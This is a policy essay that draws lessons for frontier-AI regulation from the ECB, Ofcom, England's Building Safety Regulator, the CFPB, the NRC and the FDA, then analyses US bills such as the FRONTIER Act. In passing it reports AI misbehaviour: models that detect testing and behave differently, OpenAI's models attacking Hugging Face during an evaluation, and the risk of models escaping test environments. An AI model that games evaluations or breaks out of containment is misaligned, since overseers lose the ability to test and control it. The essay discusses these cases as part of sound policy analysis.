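### The ECB borrowed most of its supervisors

Until 2014 each euro-area country supervised its own banks. EU governments gave the European Central Bank (ECB) about a year to prepare to take over supervision of the largest ones. It advertised jobs 113 times and received 25,000 applications, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016). By the end of 2014 it had filled about 85% of the posts approved for 2015. The auditors compared a sample of recruits' CVs with the job requirements and found that those recruits had the right skills. The ECB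 sets its own salaries, which probably helped it recruit.

Even so, the new staff could not have supervised 129 banking groups alone, so the ECB formed a joint team for each group and filled most of the places with people from the national authorities. In March 2016 those authorities supplied the equivalent of 846 full-time supervisors and the ECB supplied 455. The teams for the largest and most complex banks averaged about 44 people, and those for the simplest averaged about five. Many team members had supervised the same banks before. The ECB also had its own evidence about the banks from the start, because it had spent the year before the takeover checking the loan books of 130 banks and had found 25 of them short of capital.

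Borrowing staff from national authorities had drawbacks for the ECB. It based its estimate of how many people it needed on what those authorities had used under the old system, and four months after opening it asked for 117 more posts. The national authorities had first promised 1,005 people, then 834, then about 804, though the ECB attributed part of the drop to a change in who was counted. The ECB could refuse a national nominee but had no procedure for assessing one, and the 12 authorities that answered the auditors' survey reported no refusals.

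The ECB continued to depend on others for on-site staff, and said in a later reply to the auditors that it supplied only about 7% of them (ECB, 2023). In 2021, it could not staff 10% of its priority investigations in one category and 26% in another.

The auditors' findings are incomplete because the ECB refused to show them many of the documents they requested, including inspection reports. But the ECB started supervising banks on time, and its funding is secure because it covers the cost of supervision by charging banks fees, so no parliament has to approve the money each year. Its legal position is also strong, since every EU government would have to agree to change the 2013 law.

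The ECB imposed its first penalty in August 2017, when it fined Permanent TSB, an Irish bank, for failing to meet liquidity requirements in 2015 and 2016 (ECB 2017). It was already supervising banks before then, but bank supervisors work mostly by telling banks to hold more capital or change how they manage risk, and banks usually comply.

As in banking, a small number of known companies matter most in frontier AI, so a team for each developer would be practical. But Europe already had hundreds of experienced bank supervisors to borrow, and no comparable pool exists for AI.

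Bank supervisors also have a widely accepted measure to start from, the ratio of a bank's capital to its risks, which central banks have been refining since the 1980s. AI supervisors have no equivalent. Even the capital ratio can mislead. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements, and four days later they arranged its emergency sale to UBS.

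### Ofcom started before the law passed

The British government confirmed in 2020 that Ofcom would regulate online safety, three years before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. By March 2023 Ofcom had 346 people working on online safety and had spent about £56 million on the work, according to the National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023). The government let Ofcom fund this with money from radio-spectrum licences that it would otherwise have passed to the Treasury. Ofcom is due to recover what it spent from the companies it regulates.

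Ofcom hired from Google, Meta, law enforcement, child protection charities and other regulators. By April 2023 it had finished 24 research projects and studied how six companies moderated content. It had also been regulating video-sharing platforms since 2020, on a smaller scale. It learned from this to assign staff to particular companies, so it created a supervision unit for the 20 services it expected to be the largest and riskiest.

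Starting early meant that Ofcom had to prepare for a law that kept changing. Ministers added duties on fraudulent advertising and children's access to pornography, and rewrote those on content that is legal but harmful to adults. Partly because of such changes, Ofcom raised its estimate of the staff it needed from almost 350 to more than 450. It also warned that recruits might leave if Parliament took much longer to pass the law. A government that started early on AI would have to accept that some of the work would be wasted.

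After the Online Safety Act passed in October 2023, Ofcom introduced the duties in phases. It had more than 40 codes, guides and other documents to produce, and it could not enforce a duty until the relevant code was ready. It prioritised the duties on illegal content, which became enforceable in March 2025, and those on children's safety, which became enforceable that July. Companies had time to prepare, but campaigners complained that children were waiting too long for protection.

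Ofcom's first fine under the Act, in October 2025, was £20,000 against 4chan, an American message board that had ignored its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court, arguing that British law could not bind it. The National Audit Office had foreseen such enforcement problems, because most of the services covered by the Act have no corporate presence in Britain. Ofcom expected to regulate more than 100,000 services, so it needs automated monitoring. An AI regulator would watch far fewer companies but would have to understand each in much more depth, as Ofcom's unit for the largest services tries to do.

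Phasing is harder to copy in AI because the products change so quickly. Seventeen months passed between the Online Safety Act and its first enforceable safety duties, long enough for a developer releasing three model generations a year to release about four. But some duties don't need a long code. From the first day, a law could require developers to report incidents and give officials access to models, then phase in the requirements that depend on an agreed test.

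### The Building Safety Regulator became a bottleneck

Before 2023, developers of tall buildings in England could often choose who checked their plans, including private inspectors who had a commercial reason to be lenient. The Building Safety Act ended that choice. A developer now needs the regulator's approval before starting work (gateway 2) and again before anyone moves in (gateway 3).

The law gives the Building Safety Regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one. In the summer of 2025, the median time to approve a new building was 43 weeks (Specification Online, *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments*, 2026). A House of Lords committee investigated the delays and called them unacceptable. Its chair told the Lords in June 2026 that they had threatened the viability of new housing and left people living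 in unsafe buildings for longer (Westminster Brief, *The Building Safety Regulator*, 2026). The regulator was created to prevent another fire like Grenfell, but many of the applications it was slow to approve were to remove the kind of cladding that had burned there.

The committee found several causes. Each decision needed a team of specialists, such as a building inspector, a fire expert and a structural engineer, most of whom the regulator did not employ at first. It had to borrow them from other organisations and put a team together before it could begin. The ECB also relied on borrowed staff, but it had assigned them to particular banks before it opened. England was also short of inspectors, so the regulator was competing for them with local councils and fire services.

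Applicants did not know what to submit, and at first the regulator did little to tell them. But it had fair complaints about the applications. Some developers could not show how they had designed a building to avoid collapse. A common mistake was to submit a computer model in which the ventilation system pumped smoke into the fire exits. The regulator argued that the building rules had not changed, only the way it checked them.

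The law also required the Building Safety Regulator to review too many small jobs. In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, 218 of its 403 decisions concerned refurbishment inside existing buildings, according to its *Building control approval application data* (2026). The Lords committee had heard from leaseholders who needed approval for minor work on their flats. These applications took up time that specialists could have spent checking new towers.

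The Building Safety Regulator (2026) admits in its strategic plan that it was "originally set up at pace" and did not have time to develop its processes fully. Ministers appointed new leaders in June 2025 and, in January 2026, moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency that had set it up. Its headcount grew by more than 40%, to nearly 500, in the nine months to March, according to Parallel Parliament's *Building Safety Regulator* (2026). It hired its own specialists, assigned account managers to applicants and let them submit designs in stages. Yet between April and June, 493 outsiders worked on applications alongside 152 of its own staff, according to the Building Safety Regulator's (2026) quarterly figures.

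These changes helped. By November 2026 the median approval time for new buildings had fallen to 20 weeks. The legal limit is 12 weeks, and the regulator's target for March 2027 is still 18. Approvals for cladding removal and similar repairs took a median of 32 weeks, four times their limit of eight weeks.

The approval rate for new buildings has also risen sharply, to 95%. The regulator credits clearer guidance and better applications, which is plausible, but outsiders can't yet rule out that it has become more lenient. No new building that passed gateway 2 has reached the final check, and the regulator has promised to publish enforcement data but has not yet done so. There is good evidence that the regulator is processing applications faster, but little evidence on whether the buildings are safer.

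An AI regulator could face similar delays even with few developers to oversee. The Building Safety Regulator made only 42 decisions on new buildings in those 12 weeks, so a large caseload alone does not explain the delay. It lacked specialists, and applicants did not know what would satisfy it. Both problems would be worse in AI, where inspectors are scarcer and no established code corresponds to the building regulations. A 43-week wait would also last longer than two generations of models. Developers would press the government to waive the approval, and ministers who feared falling behind other countries might agree.

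### A hostile president can stop the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had one of the strongest starts of any new regulator. Congress moved consumer protection work and some staff to it from seven existing agencies, so it had experienced bank examiners when it opened in July 2011. The law required it to pay at least as well as the Federal Reserve, whose salaries are well above the ordinary federal scale. A year after opening, the Bureau made Capital One refund about $140 million to credit card customers whom the bank's call centres had misled or pressured into buying extra products. By early 2025, its actions had won consumers about $21 billion, by its own count.

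Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from politics. A president could dismiss its single director only for misconduct or neglect, and its money came from the Federal Reserve, up to a fixed limit, so Congress did not have to approve it each year. The Supreme Court struck down the restriction on dismissal in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), and presidents can now dismiss the director at will. The Court upheld the funding arrangement in 2024.

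The Federal Reserve funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but pays only what the Bureau's director requests. In January 2018 Mick Mulvaney, President Trump's acting director, requested nothing for the next quarter and ran the Bureau on its reserves. In February 2025 Russell Vought, another acting director, also declined the next payment, closed the headquarters and told staff to stop work. Two months later the Bureau tried to dismiss almost 1,500 of its 1,700 employees. A federal judge blocked the dismissals, and years of litigation may follow. The Bureau also dropped many cases, including one it had filed weeks earlier accusing Capital One of depriving savers of more than $2 billion in interest.

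Congress then reduced the Bureau's funding limit by almost half in July 2025. That autumn the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could not legally fund the Bureau while operating at a loss. A judge rejected the argument in December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

Republicans had long objected that a single official with guaranteed money was accountable to nobody. The objection had merit, because voters who dislike a regulator's policies should have some way to change them. But a new director can already change them by rewriting rules and choosing different cases. Stopping the work altogether leaves companies' legal duties in force, with far fewer people to enforce them.

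The White House's treatment of CAISI suggests that an American AI regulator would face the same danger. Good pay and protected funding would help to build a new body, but they would not keep it working under a director who wanted it to fail. The Bureau's law offers some protection because state attorneys general can enforce much of it themselves. That would work less well for AI unless the states had their own technical staff, because AI cases, unlike cases about hidden card fees, may require testing a frontier model.

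### Separating promotion from regulation

In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and also to make sure the stations were safe. By the early 1970s critics thought the commission's promotion of nuclear power was distorting its safety work. At public hearings in 1972, some scientists from the commission's own laboratories said they doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work.

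Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected reactors, while a separate agency took over research and development. The regulator inherited its staff and most of its rules from the old commission, so it could start work immediately.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inherited attitudes from its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated and found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator, more than four years after the split had given it a new name and a narrower mandate.

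Critics have since accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the opposite fault, excessive caution. They argue that a body with no responsibility for energy supply gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for power stations, so it has a strong incentive to keep demanding more studies. In 2024 Congress ordered it to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. High construction costs and weak demand also held back new reactors, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the regulator caused.

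South Korea's science ministry and the EU AI Office both promote and regulate AI. The nuclear case supports separating these jobs, but it also suggests that a separate regulator needs new staff and a duty to consider the harm caused by delay.

In other respects nuclear power is a poor model for AI. The US government had invented much of the technology, and its laboratories knew as much about reactors as the companies did, whereas AI companies know more about frontier models than the government does. A reactor stays in one place for decades, and inspectors can measure the radiation that escapes from it, but a developer can copy a model to another country in hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends a little under $1 billion a year, most of it recovered through fees, and oversees 94 operating power reactors. Their designs change slowly, while a developer may change a model every week.

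### Approval before sale

People who want governments to approve AI models before release usually point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the example to follow. Its power comes from the rule that a company may not sell a new drug until the agency approves it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, argues that the FDA is effective because it controls entry to the market, whereas a very rich company can treat fines alone as a routine expense.

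Congress built the FDA's drug approval system in stages, mostly after disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within a set period, usually 60 days. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She kept returning it as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug and to prove that the drug worked.

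Under this arrangement, the company pays for the trials and the agency checks them. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, weak evidence of safety does not prevent a release. If developers had to prove safety, officials would not need to find every danger themselves, but they would still need enough skill to spot a bad test.

The FDA's authority also starts before a drug is sold. A company that wants to test an experimental drug on people must first send the agency its plan and wait 30 days, during which officials can stop the trial. The closest equivalent in AI would be for developers to notify the regulator before they start using a new model internally, the stage at which current AI laws are weakest.

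Regulators that approve products face pressure to decide quickly. By the 1980s patients and manufacturers were complaining that Americans waited years for drugs already on sale in Europe. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge applicants fees and hire more reviewers, in return for targets on how fast it would decide. Reviews became much quicker. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. That figure fits its work on human drugs, but the share is closer to half for the whole agency, which has a budget of about $7 billion. The institute objects that the FDA renegotiates the fees with industry every five years and reports to companies on how it spent them and whether it met its deadlines. Companies that pay these fees gain influence over the agency, and this risk is greater in bodies that an industry both funds and runs, such as FINRA, which oversees American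 stockbrokers.

Drug approval is a weaker model for AI products that change after approval, because a drug remains the same molecule. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers can submit a plan that specifies which changes they expect to make and how they will test them, and the agency approves the plan together with the device. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, but most of them did one narrow task and 76% were for radiology. None used generative AI, so even the FDA has little experience of approving anything like a frontier model.

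Drug reviewers also know what a trial has to measure. A trial tests one drug on patients with one disease, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment, and counts how many recover or suffer harm. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its worst harms are too rare to count in a trial. Unlike drugs, recent models can also behave differently because someone is studying them, as Rost notes.

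The FDA had no settled measure of whether drugs worked in 1962, so the lack of one for AI safety is a weaker objection than it first appears. Congress demanded "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the agency took until 1970 to define these in detail. Meanwhile, it asked the National Academy of Sciences to help it review more than 3,000 older products, many of which turned out not to work as their makers claimed. The legal requirement came before the detailed standards and gave companies a reason to improve their trials. A similar requirement might push AI developers to produce better evidence of safety. But drug companies in the 1960s could adopt the randomised trial, which medical researchers already trusted, and nobody has yet found a comparably reliable test for a model that can detect when it is being tested.

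## Should existing agencies be strengthened or a new regulator created?

Few of these regulators started from nothing. The ECB borrowed supervisors from national authorities, and Ofcom had regulated broadcasters for two decades before it took on social media. For frontier AI, governments could likewise give existing agencies more powers and staff, or they could create a new body whose only job is to oversee the models.

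### The case for existing agencies

The harm an AI system does depends heavily on where people use it. A model that invents a fact once in a hundred answers is a nuisance in a shopping assistant but a danger in a hospital. A medicines regulator knows how to weigh that danger against the benefit to patients, but an expert on language models may not.

In its 2023 white paper on AI, the British government decided against a new regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and conflict with the work of existing regulators. For example, a company that sells software for reading X-rays might have to satisfy a medicines regulator, a privacy regulator and an AI regulator, each with its own tests.

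Opponents of a new body also expect it to start work late. Ofcom already existed and began preparing three years before the Online Safety Act passed, yet it could not enforce the first safety duties until 17 months after the Act passed. A new body without staff or offices would probably take longer.

Another risk is capture, the tendency of a regulator to end up serving the companies it oversees. An agency that oversees half a dozen companies depends on them for information and often for recruits. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to control the railways, but by the mid-twentieth century it was protecting railways and established trucking firms from new competitors. AI companies are already closely involved in writing the rules. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic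 Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

Opponents of a new body have two more arguments that its supporters tend not to address. The first is that nobody has a reliable test for a model that can tell when it is being tested, but a new regulator would be under pressure to publish requirements anyway, and companies would train their models to meet them. Agencies and courts that decide one case at a time can correct a mistake more easily. The second is that a permanent agency with the power to stop a model would give every future president a way to punish companies that he or she dislikes. The R Street Institute made that complaint about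 a single letter to Anthropic.

### The case for a new body

Sector regulators can tell the companies they oversee to stop using a flawed model, but none can make the developer fix it, and none has a reason to examine a model still in training.

The other main argument for a new regulator is that it would keep skilled staff together. If 20 agencies each hired two model evaluators, the government would employ 40, as many as the testing institute in the earlier example needed for its busiest month. But no agency could put together a team of ten, and the developer might have to answer 20 overlapping sets of questions. Britain tried something like this in February 2024, when it set aside £10 million to help its regulators build AI skills, a small fraction of what UK AISI now spends in a year.

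Strengthening an existing agency would save time in setting up the organisation, but Congress or Parliament would still have to pass new laws, as they would for a new regulator. This weakens the argument that using an existing agency is faster. No US agency has clear authority over an unreleased model, and after *Loper Bright* the courts are unlikely to read that authority into an old statute.

Existing agencies can be captured too. Even at the long-established Commerce Department, the treatment of Anthropic in June reportedly depended on a contest among White House officials and business leaders.

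### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree mainly about who should regulate AI models that nobody has yet put to a particular use. They hardly disagree about most AI products, since few people who want a new regulator want it to take over from existing agencies the job of approving software for lending or reading X-rays.

The case for a central regulator is strongest for harms that no sector agency would be watching for, such as a model helping to make a pathogen or breaking out of its developer's test environment. A central regulator would have little to do if harm came mainly from careless banks and hospitals. The events of 2026 strengthen the case for creating one, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, with no bank, hospital or other regulated customer involved.

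The other disagreement is about whether officials would use concentrated power well, and the evidence on this is less clear. A hostile director can quickly disable a single regulator, as happened at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But the FTC, which polices most of the economy, also retreated from AI cases under the same president, so spreading the work across agencies may protect it less than opponents of a single regulator hope.

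There is a strong case for a central body to regulate dangers that come from the model itself, but little reason for it to regulate most uses of the model.

### A central body that serves the others

This leads to a mixed design in which a central body examines each frontier model once and gives its findings to the sector regulators, who decide what banks or hospitals may do with the model and report failures back. For the bank whose updated model stopped catching money launderers, the banking supervisor would tell banks to bring back human reviewers, and the central body would order the developer to fix the update for everyone.

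The EU has written part of this into law. Under the AI Act, a national authority that is investigating a high-risk product and cannot get information about the model inside it can ask the EU AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The authority still needs someone who knows what to ask, but it doesn't need its own team of model specialists.

Under this design, two bodies can blame each other for a failure, and clients will have to wait for a central body that serves many of them. Sector regulators also need permission to share confidential findings, because many statutes restrict sharing. The most serious mistake would be to create a central body that can only advise. Without its own authority over developers, it could have as little influence as CAISI seems to have had in June.

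### The bills before Congress

Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The leading bills on frontier models would all put the work inside an existing department, an approach between strengthening existing agencies and creating a new regulator. A bill in the previous Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, but it did not pass.

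In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published *The Great American AI Act*, a 269-page discussion draft. It would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks or pay up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft took its text on CAISI from the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would have established the centre in law, with a director chosen by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The director would have done most of the regulating, had $100 million a year in authorised funding for three years, and been allowed to pay specialists above the ordinary federal scale.

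Safety groups objected mainly to a clause that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought this clause made it worse than no law.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Trahan is one of its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill gives the regulator's work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and does not mention CAISI.

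Obernolte has a separate bill on CAISI, H.R. 9363. The text before the House Science Committee would give the commerce secretary 60 days to formally establish the centre within NIST, where it already sits. The committee approved the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and already has secure computers and staff with security clearances. Developers would have to take part before deploying a frontier model.

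| | CAISI bill (H.R. 9363) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | CAISI, inside NIST | Programme in the Energy Department | Under Secretary in the Commerce Department |
| Rule-making | None over developers | Would propose a permanent system to Congress | Minimum contents of safety frameworks; rules for assessors |
| Licensing | None | None, but developers must take part before deployment | Licences for private assessors, not for models |
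| Information | What developers agree to share | Code, training data and weights on request | Incident reports; summaries of internal risks; assessors' full reports |
| Testing | By CAISI, with the developer's consent | By the programme, compulsory | By private assessors |
| Stop orders | None | Ban on deployment by developers that do not comply | Temporary orders from the commerce secretary |
| Head | A director | The energy secretary | Chosen by the commerce secretary |
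| Independence from the president | None | None | None |
| Funding | Congress would authorise money for the centre | The department's budget | Fees that cover registration only |
| Appeal | No orders to appeal | The ordinary courts | A hearing within the department, then a federal court in Washington |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the strongest testing power, but its ban applies to developers that refuse to take part or hand over information, not to models that perform badly in tests. The programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act can stop a dangerous model, including one that a company uses only internally, but it does not give officials the right to test models themselves, so they would have to rely on a private assessor or on whatever access CAISI had negotiated.

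### What the FRONTIER Act asks of a new office

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from the bill's enactment to finish five jobs:

- issue regulations on what a developer's safety framework must contain, covering subjects such as risk thresholds, security for model weights and decisions about internal use;
- issue regulations on licensing private assessors, including conflicts of interest, minimum standards for assessments and grounds for revoking a licence;
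- define which changes to a model or a framework are large enough to trigger new duties;
- set up a confidential channel through which developers and the public can report safety incidents;
- set up another for large developers to report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.

The three sets of technical rules need notice-and-comment rule-making, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and responds to them in the final version. If the public had 60 days to comment, 120 of the 180 days would be left to appoint the Under Secretary, hire staff, and write and revise the rules. The White House budget office also reviews significant rules before an agency proposes them and again before they become final. Each review can take up to 90 days, so the two reviews alone could use up all 180 days.

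The bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions and gives it almost no resources for this work. It authorises no money. It also grants no special hiring or pay powers, so the Under Secretary would recruit model evaluators on ordinary federal salaries. The only fees cover the cost of keeping a register of developers.

The bill might still work despite these omissions. Congress normally provides money in separate annual spending laws, and the commerce secretary could transfer staff from CAISI. But CAISI employs only a few dozen people, and the bill does not require the secretary to move any of them. The June draft covered funding and pay, and a committee could restore those provisions.

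After the first six months, the number of documents would be manageable. Suppose that eight developers each release three models a year and all fall into the bill's top tier, which covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each year, each developer would produce four summaries of internal risk, one compliance audit, three reports on new models, at least two outside assessments and two replies to those assessments. That is at least 96 documents a year, or about two a week, plus incident reports. A dozen capable people could read them, but they might not be able to tell a sound assessment from a poor one, since they would have no right to test the model themselves.

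Some duties would apply even if the Under Secretary missed the deadline for issuing rules. Large developers would still have to publish a framework within a year, much as they do under California's SB 53. But the bill would also override state law, and it sets no later start date for doing so. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as ones the bill would override.

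Companies could therefore stop following those state laws as soon as the federal bill took effect, while the federal duty to publish a framework would begin up to a year later. For up to six months, there might be no federal channel for reporting incidents. New York's new AI office would lose most of its purpose. The override covers fewer subjects than the one in the June draft, but it doesn't expire after three years. State attorneys general could still sue under the federal law if they opted in. A simple fix would be to keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement had begun.

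### When a deadline passes before the test is done

Suppose a law requires the government to test every frontier model before release, but lets the company go ahead if it has heard nothing after 30 days. An institute with 16 evaluators receives four models in the same month, each needing 30 person-weeks of work. Its evaluators can do about 68 person-weeks of work in 30 days, which is enough to test two models. The companies can legally release the other two untested.

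That law nominally covers four models but in practice covers two. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could even time its release for a busy month. The FDA was working under a similar rule when Frances Kelsey kept returning the thalidomide application.

The opposite rule would keep a model off the market until its test is finished. Every model would be tested, but a shortage of evaluators would create a queue, as it did for tower blocks in England. A reasonable compromise might let the institute extend the deadline once, with written reasons, if a quick first test of the model had worrying results.

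The FRONTIER Act contains no compulsory government test, but two of its clauses similarly depend on capacity. The largest developers must hire a licensed assessor within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one that can take on a client. The office has 180 days to write the licensing rules, but no deadline for granting a licence. If it never granted one, for lack of staff or enthusiasm, the largest developers would never have to hire an assessor.

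Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, proposes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government do the checking itself until a private market develops, and gradually hand the work over to approved assessors. That would be safer than waiting for a market, but it would need many more public evaluators than CAISI has.

The second clause, on stop orders, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary judgement that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The scale of harm that counts as catastrophic would be much the same as in California's SB 53. This provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the model suspended for longer, the secretary would have to issue a final order supported by written findings.

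The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If the developer waited until the tenth day and the secretary used the full 30, only five days would remain to issue the final order. If the secretary missed that deadline, the provisional order would lapse. The secretary could not then issue a final order, which requires a provisional order in force, or another provisional order on materially the same facts. Officials who could not examine a model properly in about six weeks would therefore lose the power to stop it on the evidence they had.

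A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on new findings. Companies would get much more protection than Anthropic had in June, because they would see the information behind the order and the secretary would have to prove the case at the hearing. But a court could not normally review a provisional order before the final one, so a company could be shut down for weeks on weak evidence.

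The rules on evidence also give the secretary an odd incentive not to publish assessment methods. Before issuing a final order, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods he or she has published, but a secretary who had published none could skip the assessment. The secretary also doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement, so a politician could still overrule the specialists, though Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

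The bill would also bar any other part of the federal government, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The ban is meant to stop officials from improvising with export law, but they could try to get around it by citing another reason, such as the danger of foreign theft. And a company that had quietly agreed to a White House request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, would be unlikely to challenge the request in court.

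### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for an independent commission

Americans who wanted a regulator free from political control used to propose a commission of several members with fixed terms, whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), and Congress used it for many later agencies.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the president must therefore control it, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory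 agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

Congress can still create an AI commission and give its members staggered terms, but a president could dismiss them all on the first day, or only those from the other party.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve separately, in *Trump v. Cook*, which it decided the same day. Roberts accepted that some offices do not exercise executive power, but Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that the opinion's examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. An AI regulator that wrote rules, fined companies and issued stop orders would be much more like the FTC. An institute that only tested models and published the results would have a better argument for protecting its leaders from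 removal by the president, though no court has ruled on such an institute.

A commission still has some advantages, because several members have to discuss a decision and a dissenter can publish reasons. But other rules would now give Congress more protection, such as a duty to publish test results, automatic notice to congressional committees, and enforcement by the states if a president shuts the federal office down. The FRONTIER Act has a version of all three, though the public would see only redacted test results.

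The ruling has no effect outside the United States. Britain could still set up an AI regulator modelled on Ofcom, at arm's length from ministers.

### Statutory powers for the testing institutes

Writing CAISI into law would make it harder for a president to abolish and give Congress a clearer basis for funding it. It would not oblige any developer to submit a model. If H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act both passed in their present form, the Commerce Department would have evaluators in one office and powers over developers in another. The obvious remedy is to let the Under Secretary order CAISI to test a model and require the developer to cooperate.

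Britain faces the same choice with UK AISI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The institute still has no statutory powers.

The most modest reform would establish the institute in law, with protected leadership and a duty to publish. That would guard against interference of the kind CAISI has suffered, but it would do nothing about companies that withhold their models. A second option would give the institute a legal right to see models and safety records before release, with another body responsible for enforcement. A third would make the institute itself the regulator.

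Aviation offers some support for the middle course. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand wreckage and records but does not punish anyone, while the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. Pilots and airlines may speak more openly to investigators who cannot fine them. UK AISI has benefited from similar openness and would probably lose some of it if its evaluators also gathered evidence for prosecutions.

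British officials fear that companies would respond to any new law by cutting off early access. That is a real risk, but Anthropic held back two models in September with no such law in place. A company could also cite a legal right of access when another government asks it not to cooperate. The right would be weakest against a developer that was willing to leave the British market or whose own government forbade it to comply.

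### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's plan

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said that a clause overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

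Requiring officials to ask a judge first would protect companies from an order like the one Anthropic received in June, and judges can act within hours in an emergency. But the government would need persuasive technical evidence from the start, which an agency without its own access to the model could rarely produce. The FRONTIER Act instead lets officials act first and gives them about six weeks to justify what they did.

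In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed considerably stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor.

Evaluators inside AI companies could monitor a model during the months when only employees use it, which would fill one of the largest gaps in current law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants for similar reasons. Such inspectors can grow too close to the people they work with, so a regulator would have to rotate them.

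The waiting period would give evaluators two or three times as long as the White House's voluntary scheme does. It would also be a heavy burden on developers. For a company that releases three models a year, the wait could take up half to three-quarters of the roughly four months between releases. Someone would also have to decide which models count as much stronger, and every developer would have reason to dispute that decision.

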